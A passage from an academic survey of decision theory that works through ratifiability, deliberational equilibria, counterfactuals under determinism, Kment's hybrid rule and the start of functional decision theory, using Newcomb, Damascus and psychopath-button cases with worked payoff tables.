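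If Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she loses 70 cents a game on average. An agent that uses CDT and doesn't change its probability of a Yankees win after the announcement always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius therefore wanted to repair CDT instead of replacing it.

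### Would the decision survive being made?

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory was the original form of EDT, proposed a test in 1983 that compares what an agent decides with what it then does. To test an act A, suppose that the agent has finally decided on A, and update its beliefs about the relevant states. Then use the updated beliefs to value each act B that it could still perform:

Σ P(S | the agent decides on A) × V(B ∧ S)

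A is *ratifiable* if no other act has a higher value than A on this supposition. The table shows the results of this test for the three problems, assuming the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Decision | Value of carrying it out | Value of switching | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 | no |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $10,000 | yes |
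| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 90 | no |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 90 | no |
| Press the button | −85 | 0 | no |
| Don't press | 0 | 9 | no |

Jeffrey hoped that an agent could use the test to reach the causal answer to Newcomb's problem without causal concepts. This works only if the agent could decide on one box and then take both through a slip that the predictor didn't foresee. If the predictor foresees slips as well, taking both boxes is a sign of an empty box even after a decision to take one, and one-boxing becomes ratifiable.

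A bigger problem is that no act passes the test in Damascus or at the button. William Harper suggested in 1986 that the man could randomise. If he tosses a coin and Death can't foresee how it will land, he has an even chance of surviving. Neither city then looks better than tossing, so the coin toss is ratifiable. But Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes a version from Paul Weirich in which Death would know the man had randomised and would hunt him down wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by giving the agent an option it didn't have.

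A rule requiring agents to choose a ratifiable act whenever one exists can also lead to terrible choices. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has filled three boxes, and the agent may take one.

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Take B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who decides on A would do better to switch to B, and vice versa. Only C is ratifiable. But an agent that takes C gets 1, and would have got 9 by taking either of the others. So a choice that could be slightly improved is not always worse than one that can't be improved.

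### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms suggested a more gradual process. The agent starts with some probability of performing each act and calculates the acts' values. It then raises the probability of the better act a little, instead of becoming certain at once that it will perform it. Since its acts are evidence about the state of the world, the agent also revises its beliefs about the state, keeping the probability of each state given each act fixed. Then it calculates the values again. It stops when its calculations give it no reason to change its probabilities.

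In the button case, if the agent's probability of pressing is p, the probability that the agent is a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.94p. Under CDT, the value of pressing is 10 minus 100 times the probability that the agent is a psychopath.

| Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | CDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.043 (at the start) | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.07 | 0.076 | 2.4 |
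| 0.096 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −38 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −85 |

The agent at first finds pressing attractive, so it becomes more inclined to press and therefore more confident that it is a psychopath. When it assigns probability 0.1 to being a psychopath, pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, and it has no reason to become more or less inclined to press. Its probability of pressing is then about 0.096. An agent that started out sure it would press would end up at the same probability. In the Damascus case, the man settles at an even chance of going to either city.

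An agent that revises its beliefs in large steps may overshoot and swing back and forth, though the swings will die down if the steps shrink suitably. Armendt notes that with more than two options, a given way of revising beliefs may have no stable resting point.

Arntzenius and Joyce both thought that the settled state determines what is rational, but for different reasons. Arntzenius held that an ideally rational person is always in that state. He called the final probabilities a "mixed decision", though the agent has no dice or coin. He acknowledged that this was odd, because it makes decision theory about how confident an agent should be that it will perform each act, not about which act to perform. Joyce instead required agents to use any relevant information they can get without giving anything up before they decide. Each step of deliberation supplies such information until the agent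 settles. The agent should then simply pick one of the tied options.

Schwarz takes a similar view of the button. He denies that CDT tells a rational agent to press, and thinks the agent should end up undecided about pressing and unsure whether it is a psychopath. Ahmed regards this kind of answer as an untenable alternative to CDT.

All these proposals require the agent to have probabilities for its own choices, which Levi and Spohn ruled out. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) also objects that the mixed-decision proposal relies on a mistaken calculation of expected utility in many of these cases. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

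Whether or not the calculations are right, the settled agent still has to act. If it chooses to press and notices its choice, its probability of being a psychopath rises to 0.95 and it will wish it had chosen not to press, so the state is stable only while the agent is undecided. And if Egan was right that pressing is irrational, a tie between pressing and not pressing is the wrong result.

The tie looks odd in the Damascus case too if travelling costs money. Reed Richter discussed unequal cases of this kind in 1984. Suppose a camel costs 10, so that Aleppo is worth 80 − 80p and Damascus is still worth 10 + 80p. The man's probability of going to Aleppo now settles at 0.4375, which makes both cities worth 45. CDT allows him to pick either. But he knows that the book is right 90 per cent of the time wherever he goes, so buying a camel seems pointless.

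A supporter of CDT can reply that, in the settled state, the man thinks Death is 55 per cent likely to be waiting in Damascus and 45 per cent likely to be in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo therefore improves his chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is exactly what the camel is worth. This is correct given his beliefs at that moment, but they will change as soon as he gets on the camel.

The state an agent settles in can also depend on its initial beliefs about what it will do. With the three boxes above, most agents will end up undecided between A and B. But an agent that starts out more than about 90 per cent sure of taking C, and considers A and B equally likely, will value C most and become surer of taking it until it is certain, for a payoff of 1. Schwarz asks whether every settled state is rationally acceptable, or only those an agent could reach by deliberating in a certain way,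 or only the best ones. He prefers the last option, which rules out C. But a supporter of CDT then has to explain why an agent that is almost sure the predictor expected C, and so would probably get nothing by taking A or B, should care that another state of mind would have been more profitable.

### Following the verdict of the moment

Armendt defends CDT without requiring the agent to settle. In his view, CDT recommends the act with the best expected effects given the agent's current beliefs. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to being a psychopath and has to act immediately, it should press the button. If deliberation has raised that probability to 0.95, it shouldn't. The second verdict doesn't show that the first was wrong, because the agent learned something in between.

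Armendt developed this reply for another of Egan's examples. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. She believes she is a good shot, but she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Hitting is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. At first she thinks she is unlikely to shoot and likely to hit if she does, so CDT favours shooting. Egan objected that if she chose to shoot, she would expect to miss. Armendt answers that once she expects to miss, CDT favours not shooting. Egan had described CDT as using the agent's *initial* views about what would cause what, but it should use her current ones.

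Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after a single step of deliberation. If Mary took another step, she would reason that people who don't shoot probably don't have the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. He thinks the agent can stop for many reasons, such as tiredness or a lack of time, and should then follow its latest verdict. Working out where deliberation would settle is hard in complicated cases, and deliberation takes time and effort. An agent that recognises the pattern can skip further deliberation and just pick.

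This is a good answer to the charge that CDT tells agents to do what they currently expect to turn out worse, but it is less satisfactory as advice. The new information in these cases comes entirely from the agent's following the previous verdict, so the agent can foresee that each verdict will lapse once accepted. Whether it should press then depends on when its deliberation happens to be interrupted.

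Armendt accepts that the agent may foresee regret, and points out that both acts bring it. But the regrets differ greatly in size, since an agent that decides not to press thinks it is missing out on 9, and one that decides to press thinks it is losing 85. David Barnett (2022) argued that ratifiability should come in degrees for cases like this, in which no option passes the test but one seems preferable to another. On this view, the agent has a reason not to press that it would lack if it only checked whether each act passed.

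### What stability costs

*Why Take Both Boxes?* describes a case in which settling on a choice costs the agent money. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between boxes A and B. If he expected the agent to take A, he put all the money in B, and if he expected B, he put it all in A. If he expected neither, he put $50 in each. The agent's other option is an envelope containing $40.

The boxes hold $100 between them, so whatever the agent believes, CDT values at least one at $50 or more and never recommends the envelope. An agent that deliberates until it settles will be torn between the two boxes and will usually leave with nothing. Taking the envelope isn't ratifiable either, because someone who had decided on it would expect $50 in each box. Yet Spencer and Wells, who defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, think the agent should take the envelope.

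Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains the envelope's appeal as a dislike of risk. An agent torn between the boxes has an even chance of getting $100 or nothing from either one, and many people would prefer a sure $40. Supporters of CDT already need a view on whether such caution is rational, and Solomon argues that they can apply it here. He thinks this also makes the button less of a problem for CDT.

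A cautious agent could follow a rule from Lara Buchak's work on risk. It starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, instead of by the probability itself. An even gamble on $100 is then worth $25, so the torn agent prefers the envelope. With the agent's initial beliefs, pressing the button is worth −90 + 0.95² × 100 = 0.25 instead of 5. But the choices are still unstable. Once the agent expects to take the envelope, it is certain that each box contains $50, and once an agent is sure it won't press the button, pressing becomes attractive again.

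Other defences of CDT question the examples themselves. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, so whether it succeeds depends on what agents choose between, which is disputed. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) denies that the button is a counterexample to CDT, though it notes that many philosophers have modified or abandoned the theory because of such cases. *Egan and Agents* instead proposes keeping EDT's formula but giving each state the same probability under every act wherever a test shows that the correlation would mislead the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes problems of this type as "uncontroversially fatal" to both theories and argues for a third. "Uncontroversially" is too strong, since many people have defended CDT against these problems.

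Getting stability may require giving up something else. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* considers a version of Savage's principle for facts that the choice doesn't affect. On this version, if two acts are equally good supposing that such a fact is false, then one is at least as good as the other overall exactly when it is at least as good supposing that the fact is true. CDT satisfies this principle. The paper argues that, given some minimal assumptions, a theory that satisfies it gives unstable advice.

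EDT avoids this problem by violating the principle. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays the extra $1,000 only if the opaque box contains the million. The two options are equally good if that box is empty, and taking both is better if it is full. According to the principle, an agent should therefore take both, but an agent using EDT still takes only the opaque box. Anyone who wants a theory that gives stable advice about the button must therefore reject a principle that makes CDT attractive in Newcomb's problem.

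### Checking a goal before adopting it

The button case is harder than the Damascus case for an agent that derives goals from its present beliefs. In Boutilier's logic, the agent gets a bad goal even if it has recorded nothing about its choice. If it believes with probability 0.95 that it isn't a psychopath, it may well treat this as a default, and then as a fact, because it can't influence whether it is one. Pressing the button is then a CK-goal.

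Boutilier's test for whether such a default is safe misses the problem because it doesn't cover acts that are evidence about the default. In his notation, ε is 0.05, δ is 10 and Δ is 100, so (1 − ε)δ is 9.5, εΔ is 5, and the default passes the test. But among people who press this button, the default is nearly always false.

A natural precaution is for the agent to add its proposed choice to its knowledge base and derive its goals again before acting. This is Jeffrey's test in a logic without probabilities. In the office example, the robot's beliefs about the rain don't change when it records that it will bring tea and turn up the heating, so its goals stay the same. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing also remains the goal. In the button example, adding either "press" or "don't press" makes the other one the goal.

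An agent that gets this result has learned that its belief about the uncontrollable fact depended on what it expected itself to do, so it can't treat that belief as fixed. A ranking alone then gives it little guidance. If it also knows how much is at stake, it can see that it would lose 10 by wrongly leaving the button alone and 90 by wrongly pressing it, and that almost everyone who presses is wrong to do so. Together these are a good reason not to press, although a strict supporter of CDT will say that the last fact is evidence about the kind of person who presses, not about what pressing would do.

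## Is it clear what would happen if the agent acted otherwise?

An agent that uses CDT has to work out what would happen if it performed each act, and in Newcomb's problem that question has two natural answers. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and someone takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear each of these statements as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen that, and you would have left with the million.
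- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, and you would have left with nothing.

The first is a *backtracking* counterfactual, because anyone who accepts it reasons backwards from the act to what must have come before it. Someone who accepts the second holds the past fixed and changes only the act and its effects.

Gibbard and Harper's formula, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals, supports two-boxing only on the second reading. On the first, the backtracking reading, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Terence Horgan defended this reading in 1981. So an agent can take one box even if it judges its acts by what would happen if it performed them.

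### Which reading suits a decision

Both readings are useful. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) uses Pearl's firing squad example. The captain signals if the court orders an execution, and each of two executioners fires if and only if the captain signals. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner.

Suppose the captain gave no signal and nobody fired. If the first executioner had fired, would the second have fired too? On a backtracking reading he would, since the first fires only on a signal and the second would have seen the same signal. On the other reading, the first fires without a signal, so the second doesn't fire. An investigator who hears a shot should use the backtracking reading, but an executioner deciding whether to fire without a signal needs the other one, because his shot won't make the captain signal.

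Stern makes the same point about Pete Carroll, an American football coach whose team lost the 2015 Super Bowl after he called a pass on its last attacking play. To call better plays in similar positions, Carroll needs to know what a run would have led to from the position he was in. Asking what would have had to go differently earlier in the game for him to call a run won't help him do that.

The best reason for backtracking in Newcomb's problem is that it matches what the agent expects to see. If the agent is certain that the predictor is never wrong, she is also certain that nobody who takes one box will find it empty, so it seems odd to count that outcome against one-boxing. A two-boxer can answer that one-boxers find the box full because the predictor filled it, and that taking one box did not cause the predictor to do so.

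Backtracking also has the drawbacks of EDT. In an extreme version of the smoking lesion, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. On a backtracking reading, a smoker can truly say "if I had abstained, I would not have had the lesion", and so would have to give up a harmless pleasure.

Ordinary English allows both readings, so it can't settle which to use. According to Gallow, Skyrms distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, and defined his own to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. This removes the ambiguity, but a two-boxer can't then cite the counterfactual as independent support, because the choice of counterfactual already depends on the principle that an agent should hold fixed what it can't influence.

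### When the past and the laws settle the act

Even that principle may be impossible to follow. Laws of nature are *deterministic* if they and the complete state of the world at one time settle what happens at every other time. If the laws are deterministic and the agent will take both boxes, the past and the laws together rule out its taking only one. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, the agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, but it can't consistently hold both fixed while supposing that it chooses differently.

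On Lewis's account, the nearest world where the agent takes one box matches ours until just before the choice, when a small "miracle", a local breach of our laws, leads the agent to choose differently. After that, events follow our laws again. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ in microscopic details that make no visible difference until the moment of choice. Gallow calls the two groups "miracle-lovers" and "backtrackers". Backtrackers of this kind needn't agree with Horgan, because they still hold fixed visible past events such as the predictor's forecast.

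For most decisions, it doesn't matter which group is right. Ahmed designed two bets where it does, and used them to argue against CDT.

The first is a bet on the past. An agent can raise its arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on a proposition P. P is true if yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that the arm would stay down. The agent is certain that determinism is true. Kment gives these payoffs:

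| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, and the agent can't change what happened yesterday. If q is its probability for P, the miracle-lover's version of CDT assigns a value of 11q − 1 to raising the arm and 11q − 10 to keeping it down. But the agent also knows that it will raise its arm only if P is false, so it is certain to lose $1 by raising it. It is equally certain to win $1 by keeping it down. EDT favours keeping it down, which Ahmed and Kment think is clearly right.

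The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and someone who takes both boxes there may also be willing to raise the arm here. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz writes that doing so looks like the better choice to him, so he doesn't count this bet as a serious challenge to CDT.

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives a case that is harder to accept. Simone is 99 per cent sure of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H would win her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and lose her $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. Using the counterfactuals "if H is true, I would win a car by betting" and "if H is false, I would lose $10", she would value the bet at about $9,900. But if she bets and the laws hold, H is false and she loses $10.

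### A scientist who should deny what she believes

Ahmed's second bet is on the laws of nature, and Schwarz regards it as the real challenge. A scientist has strong evidence for a system of deterministic laws, L. She must end her paper by either endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0. She should obviously endorse L.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, explain how the miracle-lover's version of CDT goes wrong when an agent must endorse or deny L, a statement of the laws of nature. If L is true and she endorses it, denying it would have taken a miracle. That miracle would have been an exception to L, so L would have been false and her denial right. If L is true and she denies it, endorsing it would have taken a miracle, so her endorsement would have been wrong.

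Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of L and 90 per cent sure that she will endorse it, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that if L is in fact false, it would be false whatever she wrote.

| | Probability | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.891 | right | right |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.099 | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | 0.01 | wrong | right |

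Endorsing L is worth 0.891 and denying it is worth 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901. So she should deny a theory that she is 99 per cent sure is true. The figures don't matter much, because in every row where she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it.

Backtrackers avoid this result because they think the laws would have been the same whatever she wrote, which makes endorsing L worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. They also get the first bet right, because they think that if the agent had raised its arm, yesterday would have been slightly different and P would have been false.

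But Kment shows that a small change to the first bet defeats them as well. Let P now be the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, together with yesterday's state *as it actually was*, make it inevitable that the arm stays down. If the laws would have been the same whatever the agent did, P's truth value would have been the same too. Raising the arm then pays $9 more in each column, as before. So those who hold the past fixed and those who hold the laws fixed each face a troublesome bet.

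One way out is to deny that the laws or the initial state of the universe would have differed if you had chosen otherwise. Gallow takes this view and develops an account of counterfactuals that permits it in a separate paper. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, allows counterfactuals that hold neither fixed. These proposals complicate the standard theory of counterfactuals, but they let supporters of CDT keep the rule that an agent should choose based on what would happen.

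Changing the account of counterfactuals may not be enough. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist*, considers every theory on which an agent evaluates an act by supposing that it performs the act. He argues that none of them can favour both endorsing L and two-boxing in a Newcomb-type case that depends on the same laws. If he is right, a two-boxer has to give up either one of these verdicts or this way of evaluating acts.

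### Ignoring outcomes that cannot happen

Sandgren and Williamson think that Simone's counterfactual is true but irrelevant. She would win a car if she bet on a true H, but she knows that this could only happen with different laws, so hoping for it is wishful thinking. They propose a *selective* version of CDT with three steps:

1. For each act, cross out the outcomes that the agent is certain could come about only through a breach of the laws.
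2. Scale up the probabilities of the remaining states for that act until they add to 1.
3. Calculate expected utility in the usual causal way, using the new probabilities.

In the bet on the past, this removes the $10 gain for raising the arm and the $10 loss for keeping it down. That leaves a $1 loss for raising it and a $1 gain for keeping it down, so the agent keeps its arm down. In Newcomb's problem this removes nothing, because no law forbids taking one box and finding it empty, so the agent still takes both. Ordinary believers in determinism also choose as before, because they think the laws rule out some of the outcomes they are considering but don't know which.

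Kment objects that the first step is too coarse. Suppose somebody yesterday tossed a coin with a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. Raising the arm now wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. With either act, the agent could win or lose without breaking any law, so the selective theory crosses out nothing. Under the theory, raising the arm has a value of 0.6q + 0.4 and keeping it down has a value of 0.6q, where q is again the probability of P, so raising the arm is the better act. But an agent that raises its arm knows that P is false, so it can win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. An agent that keeps its arm down wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6.

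The selective theory also fails in the bet on the laws, so Williamson and Sandgren added a second repair. They suggest that when we imagine the scientist denying L, we can keep both L and the past as they are, even though this describes an impossible world. Whether L is true then doesn't depend on which option she takes, and endorsing it is worth 0.99. Their alternative is that CDT applies only if the agent's choice makes no difference to which act would lead to which outcome. The scientist's problem fails this requirement, so on this view it isn't a genuine decision. That seems hard to accept, since it looks like an easy decision.

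Joyce used a similar idea to defend raising the arm in a version of the first bet. He argued that if the laws settle what the agent does, it isn't really facing a choice, so it should assess its options on the assumption that the laws don't settle this. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly certain of determinism would have to bet against it to gain the extra dollar.

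### Kment's rule

Kment's own proposal starts from the *unaffected* facts, which are those that are not causal consequences of the agent's decision and are distinct from the acts themselves. The past and the laws are unaffected, and so are many future facts. Suppose you decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and then 17 wins. It seems right that you would have won if you had bought it, which assumes that the draw would have gone the same way. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might not have won, because the choice of machine helps cause the result.

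The *real value* of an act, RV(A), is the value of the outcome in those possible worlds where the agent performs A and every unaffected fact is as it actually is. If the unaffected facts rule A out, there are no such worlds and A has no real value. Write ♦A for the claim that the unaffected facts leave A possible. Kment's full rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

U(A) = E(RV(A) | ♦A)

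This is the real value that the agent expects A to have, on the assumption that A is possible. (Kment states the rule for cases in which an act and the unaffected facts together settle the outcome.)

He motivates the rule by imagining an adviser who shares the agent's values and knows every unaffected fact. The agent doesn't know what value the adviser would give each act, so it uses its best estimate. If the facts rule out an act, the adviser can't give it a value, so the agent considers only the cases in which the adviser can.

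In the bet on the past, raising the arm is possible only if P is false, so its value is −1. Keeping it down is possible only if P is true, so its value is 1. The rule also gives the expected answer in the coin version, and usually in the bet on the laws.

It doesn't always do so in the latter. In one of Kment's examples, the scientist knows that exactly one of three things is true:

- L is true, and determines that she will deny L (probability 0.6).
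- L is true, and determines that she will endorse L (probability 0.1).
- L is false, and nothing determines what she will write (probability 0.3).

When she assesses endorsing L, she leaves out the first possibility. The other two have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so L is true with probability 1/4. When she assesses denying L, she leaves out the second possibility, so L is false with probability 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So she should deny L, although she is 70 per cent sure that it's true and her choice is no evidence either way. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Many people will see it as a milder form of the problem he set out to solve.

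Kment proves that his rule is a mixture of EDT and CDT. If the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine its act, the rule gives the same values as EDT. If it is certain that they don't, the rule gives the same values as CDT. Otherwise, the value of each act is a weighted average of the two. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and an even chance that the million is there, the values in Newcomb's problem are:

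| | Act determined | Act not determined |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

So the agent should take one box if it is certain of the first column and both if it is certain of the second. Critics object that this recommendation changes too abruptly. An agent might believe that the past and the laws make one of its acts 99 per cent likely, then 99.9, then 99.99. It should take both boxes at each of these stages, but only one once it is certain that they settle its act completely. Kment replies that the agent's probability for the million, *given that taking one box is possible*, changes just as abruptly, from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump, but someone who doubts that such a small difference should matter can object to his use of that probability for the same reason.

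The rule also favours two-boxing less often than the table suggests. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to make either choice, and thinks the figures in the table apply whether or not its act is determined. The evidential part then outweighs the causal part if the agent thinks the probability that its act is determined is more than about 0.2 per cent. Few people are that sure their choices are undetermined, so in practice Kment's rule would lead nearly everyone to take one box.

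### When nothing settles what would have happened

Determinism makes it hard to imagine the agent acting otherwise. If the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Gallow sorts versions of causal decision theory by how much they require to be settled about this.

| Version of CDT | What must be settled for each act |
|---|---|
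| Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper | which outcome would result |
| Lewis, Skyrms | what the chance of each outcome would be |
| Sobel, Joyce | neither |

An agent can evaluate a bet on a coin toss using the chances of heads and tails, but in other cases even the chances may be unsettled. Joyce asks how likely it is that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, that child would become a dentist. He thought that the actual facts don't determine an answer.

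Joyce and Sobel therefore let the agent spread probability over the worlds that might have resulted, and this spread need not match any objective chance. Joyce only sets limits on it. Suppose you are half sure that the chance of a dentist would be 2 per cent, and half sure that there would be no definite chance. Your probability for a dentist, supposing that you had the child, must then be between 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51. This range is wide enough that two agents with the same information and values could reasonably make different decisions. Allowing this seems better than inventing a chance, but it means that CDT determines fewer decisions than its formulas suggest.

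Hedden prefers the first version in the table. He calls it *counterfactual decision theory* and contrasts it with CDT "properly so-called", which he takes to be about what acts cause. In one of his examples of the difference, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you threw yours, it would knock the other rock aside, and your throw would cause the window to break. But the window will break whatever you do, so you may as well save your energy.

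Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw, but denies that this counts against CDT. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. If you threw, you would cause the window to break, and might owe the owner a new one, but you have no influence over whether it breaks. CDT's founders formulated it in terms of influence. The slogan that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects is slightly inaccurate in such cases, because the broken window would be an effect of your throw but gives you no reason to throw.

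Hedden also objects that an act can be worth doing for its own sake. Suppose you enjoy walks and have time for one before a dinner that somebody has already cooked. A walk doesn't cause itself, so CDT might seem to give it no value. Gallow replies that in Lewis's formula the agent values each act *together with* each state. If a walk and cake for dinner are each worth 2, and there is a 50% chance of cake, walking is worth 3 and staying home is worth 1.

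Hedden's last example is a variant of Ahmed's first bet. Let Q be the proposition that, given how the universe began and what its laws are, you are bound to take bet A.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | $10 | −$1 |

Hedden argues that you have no control over the initial state or the laws, and that CDT therefore treats Q as fixed and forbids bet A. Gallow finds two mistakes in this argument. First, nobody can take bet B when Q is true, so the $10 is not a possible result and bet B isn't better in both columns. Second, you can control a combination of two things without controlling either one. In his example, you choose how to prepare two photons before they reach a filter. Each has a 50 per cent chance of getting through whichever option you take, but the chance that both do is 41 per cent with one option and 9 per cent with the other.

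CDT still doesn't give a satisfying answer about Hedden's bets. Gallow calculates that the miracle-lover's version of CDT values bet A at 11p − 10, where p is your probability of taking it, and bet B at −1. On this version, you should take A only if you are already more than about 82 per cent sure that you will. This is the same instability as in the button case. But Hedden's theory gives the same advice if he interprets the counterfactuals the same way, so the example gives no reason to prefer his theory to CDT.

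### Can an agent do without counterfactuals?

Perhaps an agent should avoid the trouble counterfactuals cause by choosing without them. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that it can do so using material conditionals. A *material conditional*, "if A then B", is true exactly when A is false or B is true, so we can check it without comparing how near other worlds are to ours.

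Material conditionals seem a poor guide to action because they are true whenever their first half is false. If the robot in the office is certain that it will leave the thermostat low, it must accept both "if I turn it up, the office will be warm" and "if I turn it up, the office will flood". Bonanno avoids this by assuming that a deliberating agent thinks it might perform any of its available acts. The robot then believes "if I turn it up, the office will be warm" only if the office is warm in every world it considers possible where it turns the thermostat up. It no longer believes that the office will flood if it turns the thermostat up.

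His example is Bob, who is about to take a shower in an Italian hotel. One tap has no label and the other has a "c", which Bob takes to mean "cold" but which stands for *caldo*, "hot". Bob considers two worlds possible. In one he turns the unlabelled tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the "c" tap and gets cold water. He therefore believes a material conditional about each tap, and it is rational for him to turn the unlabelled one, although he will get a cold shower.

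Under this assumption, Bob doesn't treat his choice as settled, so he can compare all his options, as the robot can under Boutilier's remedy. Bonanno supports the assumption with Levi's claim that a deliberating agent can't predict its own choice, but it would be enough for the agent to consider every act possible, which it can do even if it thinks one very likely.

Material conditionals don't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem, though. Suppose an agent is certain that the predictor is right, and so considers only two worlds possible, one in which it takes one box and gets the million and one in which it takes both and gets $1,000. It will believe "if I take one box, I will get the million" and "if I take both, I will get $1,000", and choosing by these conditionals means taking one box. This is conditioning in a logic without probabilities. To take both boxes, the agent would need a reason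 to give weight to worlds in which the predictor is wrong, even though it is certain that they aren't actual. Counterfactuals were meant to supply that reason. Counterfactuals are unnecessary for an ordinary choice between two taps, because neither choice is evidence about the plumbing.

An agent can also do without worlds and miracles by relying on interventions. If it knows the probability of each outcome given do(A), for every act A, it can calculate expected utility. It doesn't have to know how the past or the laws would have allowed it to act differently. It can often learn these probabilities from experiments, as the casino inspectors did by assigning gamblers to machines at random.

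Interventions are enough for the office and firing squad cases, but not for Ahmed's bets. If a network shows P as a cause of whether the arm goes up, intervening to raise the arm leaves P unchanged. The agent then has to give some weight to winning $10, which it knows is impossible. An agent can use interventions without answering the question about determinism only if no payoff depends on the answer.

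### Caring about what would have happened

A separate dispute concerns whether an agent's *utilities* may depend on counterfactuals. Suppose that half of patients recover with a drug, and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A doctor who cares only about how many patients recover will be indifferent to the drug in both cases. A doctor who thinks it especially bad to kill someone who would have recovered untreated will withhold it in the second case.

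The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject utilities of this kind. No trial of the drug can show by itself which story is true, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both results. The doctor would need assumptions beyond the recovery rates. But the difference between the two stories matters a great deal to the patients, and many people think a doctor should care about it.

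Whichever side is right about the doctor, the answer doesn't favour EDT or CDT. EDT and CDT differ over how probable each outcome is, given an act, while this dispute is about what makes an outcome good or bad. A doctor who cares only about recoveries can use either theory, and so can one who also cares about what would have happened otherwise.

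## Should the agent vary its act or its whole policy?

Supporters of EDT and CDT agree that an agent should suppose that it performs an act, but they disagree about how it should do so. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent should instead suppose that its decision procedure, the method it uses to turn beliefs and goals into a choice, gave a different answer. The same procedure may be running elsewhere, for instance in a twin or in a predictor's model of the agent, so a different answer could change more than the agent's own act.

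### One procedure in two places

Suppose two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too, because both displays depend on the result of the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't connected in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

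*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the view that one should choose the output of one's decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. An agent can apply it in four steps:

1. Draw a causal network like Pearl's, and include a variable for the output of its own procedure in the present situation.
2. Draw arrows from this variable to its act and to anything else that depends on the output, such as a good prediction.
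3. Set the variable to each possible output in turn, by intervention, and follow the arrows forward.
4. Choose the output with the highest expected utility.

In the network for Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows start from the output:

- output → act → payoff
- output → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which is partway along the first chain, so the contents of the box stay the same. An FDT agent intervenes where both chains begin. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the probability that the box contains the million is 0.99 when the output is set to "one box" and 0.01 when it is set to "both boxes". The expected values are then $990,000 and $11,000, as they are under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

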